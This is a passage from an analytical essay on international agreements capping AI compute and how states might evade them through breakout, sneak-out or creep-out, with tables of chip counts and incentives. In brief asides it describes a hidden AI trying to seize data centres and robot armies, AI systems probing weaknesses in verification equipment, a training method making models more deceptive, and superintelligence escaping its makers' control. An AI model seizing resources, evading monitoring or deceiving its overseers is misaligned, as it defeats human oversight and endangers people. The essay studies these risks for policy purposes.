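Tests could supply the missing rate. The MIRI draft allows the technical body to test models from legal training runs. If this year's models trained with 10^23 FLOP can do what required 3 × 10^23 FLOP last year, the body has measured the drift directly. The proposal to set limits by breakout time would rely even more on such judgments.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Developers who train for well-known benchmarks get scores that exaggerate real progress, while a state that wants the cap to stay where it is could train its models to do badly on whatever the inspectors measure. Scher and colleagues also note that a new prompting method might suddenly make an old model much better at some critical task, so a test shows only what a model can do with the methods known at the time. Tests also come only after training, so they are better suited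 to adjusting a compute cap than to replacing it.

### Restricting research

Limits on research would slow the algorithmic progress that causes the drift. If they cut that progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, it would take almost nine years, instead of 2.1, for a fixed cap to permit ten times the effective compute, so even imperfect restrictions can help a lot. They would also reduce the risk of sudden jumps, which can't be scheduled for in advance. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

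The MIRI draft divides restricted research into work that states must monitor and work that they must ban. It would place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations and track where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite precedents for such control, including American law, which since 1946 has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, and the limits on certain genetic experiments that biologists accepted after a 1975 conference at Asilomar.

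The obvious objection to a research ban is that research is hard to observe. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. Millions of people know the basics of AI, and ideas don't give off heat that a satellite could detect. How much this matters depends on whether important advances must be tested in large experiments, which is disputed. If they must, the chip rules already restrict most of the dangerous research. If small clusters are enough, as they apparently were for about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, some research will evade a ban.

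Even then, inspectors have a second chance to detect forbidden research, because an algorithm is of little use until someone trains a model with it. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so an unknown technique in the code is evidence of such research. A state can avoid this check by using its discoveries only at hidden sites, but then it needs hidden chips and faces all the risks of a sneak-out.

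The vagueness of a research ban may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of detecting violations. In principle, anyone can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. But people can disagree about whether a paper on medical AI "materially" advances general capabilities, and each lenient ruling makes the next one easier. Acton concluded from Iran that a precise, permissive agreement lasts better than a strict, vague one. Negotiators can't simply apply that advice to AI, because the precise compute limit loses force over time and the research ban meant to prevent this is vague.

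AI systems that do research make both problems worse. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the field much, so they concentrated on training and left inference largely free. That judgment is now out of date. A member could use a permitted model in a declared data centre to develop better algorithms, and the computation would look like any other inference. To rule this out, inspectors would have to see what the models are asked to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

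## Which path AI's footprint favours

A government that has decided to escape a limit on AI will compare what each path could bring with what failure would cost. Put simply,

value of a path = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of being stopped × penalty).

The gain is how much more the state gets than it would have had by complying. The two chances don't have to add up to 100%, because a project can also fail without anyone stopping it. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

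| Path | Chance of success | Gain | Chance of being stopped | Penalty | Value | Value if the gain is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 35% | 100 | 60% | 60 | −1 | 69 |
| Sneak-out | 25% | 100 | 50% | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| Creep-out | 60% | 20 | 40% | 5 | 10 | 34 |

With these numbers, creep-out is best for a government with modest expectations of AI, and breakout is best for one that expects AI to decide who dominates the world, even if both have the same chips and face the same inspectors.

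In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, because the state could not test such an attack beforehand and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons. If Fearon is right, a state would gain less from a breakout than many people in AI expect. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

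The gain also depends on how quickly the other states respond. If they detect a defection, they can drop the limits too, so the defector keeps only the lead it has built by then. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore judges an agreement's stability by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race.

### A superpower, a middle power and a company

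The next table uses the *Plan A* scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029. According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the compute before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. That gives the United States 160 million, China 16 million and all other countries together 24 million. The table assumes 2 million for a middle power and 20 million for a leading company.

"Time needed" is how long the actor would take to match a year's progress by a company with 20 million chips. It follows the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that an intelligence explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute. The middle power's hidden stock is a guess based on Koopmanschap and Barten, who can't rule out concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

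| Actor and path | Compute available (H100-equivalents) | Time needed | Visibility | Ambiguity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower, breakout | 16 million (China), 160 million (United States) | 14 months (China), 10 weeks (United States) | Obvious at once | Almost none | Low, because rivals start racing too |
| Superpower, sneak-out | 0.2–2.8 million | 5 years to several decades | Low, but the risk of discovery adds up | High while others only suspect it | High until discovery |
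| Superpower, creep-out | All declared chips, within the rules | Years | Steps visible, purpose unclear | High | Partial, because knowledge remains |
| Middle power, breakout | 2 million | 6 years | Obvious at once | Almost none | High, because it can give in long before it finishes |
| Middle power, sneak-out | 10,000–100,000 | 60 years or more | Low | High while others only suspect it | High until discovery |
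| Middle power, creep-out | 2 million, within the rules | Years | Steps visible, purpose unclear | High | High, because larger states can put pressure on it |
| Company, breakout | 20 million, until its government steps in | 1 year | Obvious at once | Almost none | High, because its government can close the sites |
| Company, sneak-out | 2 million, if it misuses a tenth of its chips | 6 years | Low from outside, higher for staff | Fairly high, because it can call the work permitted | High |
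| Company, creep-out | 20 million, within the rules | Months to years | Partly public | High | Partial, because knowledge remains |

The longest times show only that a middle power can't succeed with hidden chips alone. It could still steal a model or work with a larger state. MIRI warns that members of an agreement might secretly move research to countries that haven't joined, where inspectors have no right of entry. The member would provide the money and perhaps the chips, and the host would provide the site. Even a few researchers who moved abroad could help such a programme a lot, because few people have the necessary skills. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore ban members and their citizens from helping with prohibited research anywhere, and deny chips to countries that stay outside.

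Middle powers also matter because they can catch up while the superpowers pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. That is faster than the table suggests, because reproducing known methods takes less compute than developing new ones.

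Unlike states, companies can't withdraw from a treaty, and their own government can close them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026. A company without its government's support therefore has little to gain from open defiance and much more to gain from creep-out, through research close to the limits and lobbying for exemptions. If the government supports it, the company's chips and staff become part of a state's breakout.

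### The case for breaking out

Breakout's main attraction is scale. In the example above, China could use 16 million chips openly but might be able to hide only 1.5 million. A government that chooses breakout has to believe that it can finish before the others respond effectively, that they will hesitate to punish it, and that the resulting lead will be worth having.

With little research left and a lot of AI help, the state may well finish in time. Other governments may also hesitate, since Forethought expects them to be reluctant to destroy their own data centres to punish a rival.

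The value of the lead is more doubtful, because the other countries can start racing too. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a violation restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. If China broke out in 2029, it would start a race against the United States, which would have ten times its compute and be more likely to win. The United States also has less need of an agreement. One *Plan A* author told a critic that the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal.

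*Plan A* would change this by making the powers more equal. According to Forethought, by 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. A lead of less than two to one gives the United States less reason to expect victory, but it gives China more. Equality has another drawback in Gan's model, because when rivals have the same capability, the complying one has less time to respond to a secret advance.

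A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that breakout is the main danger. The reader argued that states almost never defect openly and prefer quiet, deniable interference that stays below the threshold for retaliation. The reader's example was preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, which some Americans seriously advocated but never happened. The example doesn't involve a state leaving a treaty, but the argument fits the history of the NPT, in which only North Korea has completed an open breakout.

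### The case for hiding

A sneak-out avoids the alarm that a breakout sets off. To succeed, the state must hide enough chips until the work is done, then use the result before others can react.

A small stock of chips is easier to hide but has to stay hidden for longer. Under the sixfold rule, doubling the hidden stock shortens the project by a factor of about 1.7, so a larger project is safer for the cheat as long as doubling it raises the yearly risk of discovery by less than about 70%. A small, slow project is safer if the risk grows in proportion to the number of chips, while a large one is safer if the risk depends mostly on a core staff that doesn't grow with the project. This suggests that inspectors should look hardest for things that increase with size, such as power use, deliveries and maintenance crews.

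A hidden project could gain more from what others publish than from extra chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates how much of the declared programmes' progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form. The estimate is 38% if companies had to publish their training code and algorithms, 24% if selected auditors saw them in isolation and reported only what mattered for safety, and 7% if the auditors communicated almost nothing. Openness therefore makes creep-out easier to notice, but it also gives a state attempting a sneak-out research it can use.

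The same author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20%, and thinks neither side may attempt a large one. A colleague estimates a 50% chance, roughly, that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. The author expects outcomes to be about 1.3 times better after a breakdown than after a successful covert project, which still leaves breakdown as roughly twice as large a risk.

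These figures are personal judgements about one plan. They also don't show whether breakout is more likely than creep-out, because "breaks down or degrades" includes both, as well as agreements that the members end by consent.

### The case for creeping

Creep-out works if each step is legal or debatable, nobody adds up the steps, they eventually lead to something valuable, and rivals don't do the same. The state doesn't have to build anything in secret or break with the agreement.

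The steps are unusually debatable when the technology is AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are closely connected and often work identically, so telling them apart requires access to a state's economic and military secrets. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has a fairly narrow range of uses and needs visible plants. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. This might help with limits on weapons, but a cap on general capability would still be just as hard to interpret.

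A critic of *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan, makes a similar point about punishment. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning of a dangerous advance in AI would come from experts known for disagreeing. *Plan A* also has no fixed procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi gives in. A co-author replied that the group had deliberately left the procedure open and would welcome a better one.

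Another critic imagined how such a dispute might go. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data meant to make its model more pleasant to use, and its regulator approves. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. By the time American officials have talked to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more deceptive. The critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold through this kind of regulation.

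Creep-out is also a poor way to gain a lead. In the story, everyone has the new method within weeks, so India is no further ahead than before. But if the agreement was meant to keep all models below a dangerous level, it has still failed, though a government that worries only about its rival's relative strength might not mind.

For a superpower, creep-out looks like the most natural way to start. Chips, buildings and power stations are easy to count, but algorithms, training data and the purpose of a computation are hard to track, and many agreements would leave much of the work on algorithms and data legal. To gain a lead, though, the state will probably have to combine creep-out with another path.

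### How the level of the cap shifts the risk

The fewer legal, monitored chips a cap allows, the more hidden chips matter by comparison and the slower an open sprint would be. *Plan A* and its critics argued over this using the example of 100,000 hidden GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

One critic suggested that if governments had the will for *Plan A*, they could go further and dismantle the chip industry. They would destroy many existing GPUs, the factories, and the machines that make the most advanced chips, and disperse the teams with the necessary know-how. The critic thought that if the agreement later collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train the most advanced models again.

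One author thought this might be at least as good as *Plan A*, but worried about what a covert project with 100,000 GPUs could do while everyone else made no progress. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient. It could then be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years later.

The critic had several answers. Only the United States or China could hide that many chips, and neither would try if it feared AI enough to blow up its own factories. Espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover the project, and other states would then very probably bomb it. Most GPUs would break after about five years of use. Even a very capable AI would need factories and robots to win a war, and building them would attract attention in a world with little advanced industry. Under *Plan A*, by contrast, a hidden AI could try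 to seize some of the enormous data centres and robot armies that already existed.

Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents. It wants a model that needs 10^27 FLOP and research that would take a year with a million chips. It has 1 million declared chips under the low cap and 100 million under the high cap. Preparing for a breakout takes 30 days, and the other states need 90 days in total to detect a breakout and respond.

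| | Low cap | High cap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 1 million | 100 million |
| Hidden chips compared with declared ones | 10% | 0.1% |
| Research in a breakout | 365 days | 10 days |
| Training run in a breakout | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Breakout time | 14 months | 40 days |
| Warning margin | 11 months | −50 days |
| Sneak-out time with the hidden chips | About 7 years | About 7 years |
| Models that others have by then | Still under the cap | Probably much stronger |

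Under the high cap, the warning margin goes from comfortable to negative. The estimate of ten days for the research is doubtful, because the sixfold rule may not hold over a hundredfold increase and some experiments can't be rushed. But even if the research took five times as long, the state would still finish before the others could respond.

The sneak-out takes about seven years in both worlds. Under the high cap, the other states have stronger models to defend themselves with by then. Those models should help against cyberattacks, but perhaps not against a superintelligence that its own makers can't control.

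Chip wear could matter more than either side in the exchange assumed. If chips last five years on average and fail at a steady rate, the six years of research included in the sneak-out would stretch to about 17, by which time only 3% of the chips would still work. The five-year lifetime is only a forum reader's impression. A state could also avoid some of the loss by keeping spare chips in storage. But a low cap that also stops chip production would clearly make a hidden stock harder to sustain.

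Assuming the hidden stock stays the same also favours the high cap, because a world with more chips has more to divert. To be sure that a state isn't misusing 100,000 chips, inspectors have to account for 90% of its stock if it has a million chips, and 99.9% if it has 100 million. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that verification gets harder in this way.

The low cap is therefore safer if the main fear is that anyone will build superintelligence, while the high cap has advantages if the main fear is falling behind a secret rival. Negotiators could also try to make a hidden stock less useful under either cap. Forethought suggests steering research towards algorithms that work only at very large scale, and designing chips and software together so that the best programs run badly on anyone else's hardware.

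However, the low cap gives up more of AI's benefits, so governments and voters may tire of it sooner. If they stop keeping to it, it loses its safety advantage.

### Combining the paths

A state can creep within the limits until a breakout would take much less time. With a million H100s and no help from AI, the breakout in the earlier example took 398 days. If better models allowed under the limits made the research ten times faster, it would take 70. A state that waited for such models would shorten its breakout by almost eleven months without violating anything. Iran also shortened its breakout time after 2019, but it had to exceed its limits to do so. Inspectors who only count violations would miss this change, so they should also estimate each member's breakout time and report when it shrinks.

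A state can also work in secret until it is discovered, and then withdraw. Suppose China uses 1.5 million hidden chips for a project that would take seven and a half years, and foreign intelligence discovers it after five. Finishing in secret would take another two and a half years. If China withdrew and added its 16 million declared chips, it would finish in four or five months. If it had broken out at the start, the whole project would have taken more than a year.

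Discovery can make matters worse in the short run, because a government that already expects punishment has less to lose by racing. North Korea took this route. Before announcing what they had found, the other states would need a plan to stop a breakout, and perhaps an offer that made surrendering the hidden chips more attractive than racing. Withdrawing from the draft treaty offers no protection. According to MIRI, a state that leaves and races for superintelligence remains a legitimate target for sanctions, cyberattacks and the seizure of its hardware.

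In the third combination, a state hides chips before the agreement begins and then joins. 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, which is cheap insurance for a large power. The state may intend to use them only if its rival cheats. But the rival can't know that, and if it suspects a hidden reserve, it has a reason to keep one too.

A secret reserve of 1.5 million chips would add less than a tenth to China's declared 16 million, so it would hardly speed up an ordinary breakout. It would be far more valuable if the other side could destroy or lock the declared chips, as *Plan A* proposes. The plan allows each power a protected reserve, and a secret one on top of that would upset the balance between them when they relied on that balance most.

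Timing affects how dangerous such a reserve is. *Additional research for Plan A* says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding, because a state could then hide very capable models along with its chips.

### Whether fear of AI deters cheating

Many supporters of an agreement think governments would cheat less if they understood how dangerous superintelligence is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives the most careful version of this argument. It argues that if superintelligence endangers its own makers, the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. It says people who expect cheating tend to picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

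A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 100 | 0 |
| State cheats | 70 | 30 |

If p is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 100p and cheating is worth 70p + 30(1 − p). Complying is better once p is above 50%. Suppose leaders become more afraid of AI, so that cheating alone is worth only 40 and a race only 10. Complying is better once p is above 14%. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cheating alone might be worth 120, cheating would be better whatever the value of p.

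Greater fear therefore makes imperfect verification more acceptable. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that verification's main role might be to create some initial trust, which would grow as states saw each other comply.

The example leaves out cheating by a small amount. In the discussion of *Plan A*, one reader objected that the United States and China could each always gain some power by building AI slightly stronger than was best for both. If they thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower cap but still cheat on it. The objection is serious because negotiators would presumably set the cap well below the dangerous level, where exceeding it slightly is unlikely to cause a disaster. Fear of disaster should therefore deter a sprint to superintelligence more than it deters creep-out.

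Governments also weigh their fear of AI against other fears. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that they fear dependence, surprise and strategic inferiority, and that each would have to slow down today even though its rival might not have. This lowers p in the table above. Fear of an AI disaster can even encourage cheating if leaders think someone will build superintelligence anyway and would rather build it themselves.

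How much fear it takes for a leader to hold back depends on the path. A leader who is moderately worried may sign a deal that binds both sides. But if researchers discovered an algorithm so efficient that either government could run superintelligence without the other noticing, each would have to refuse to use it even if it expected the other to go ahead. That takes a much stronger conviction than signing the agreement did, as one participant in the *Plan A* discussion pointed out, and the conviction would have to last through every change of leader.

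### When AI does most of the research

Automation makes a hidden project harder to detect and creep-out harder to stop, but it probably helps breakout most, because a state that breaks out has the most chips for running AI researchers. A hidden project can run fewer of them because it has only a small stock of chips.

A cheating state could also use its AI systems against the inspectors. Forethought points out that millions of systems with the skills of human experts could search for weaknesses in the verification equipment. It proposes that AI developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because the people who improve the equipment need to study the same weaknesses. Inspectors would have AI systems too, which could examine far more records than people can. Whether this would favour the inspectors is unknown and may depend on which side has access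 to the better models.

Automated research would also shorten the time that counting chips stays useful. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and an agreement between powers that don't trust each other would no longer be possible. Its author hopes that point is still a few decades away. It could come considerably sooner if AI systems improve algorithms much faster than people have.
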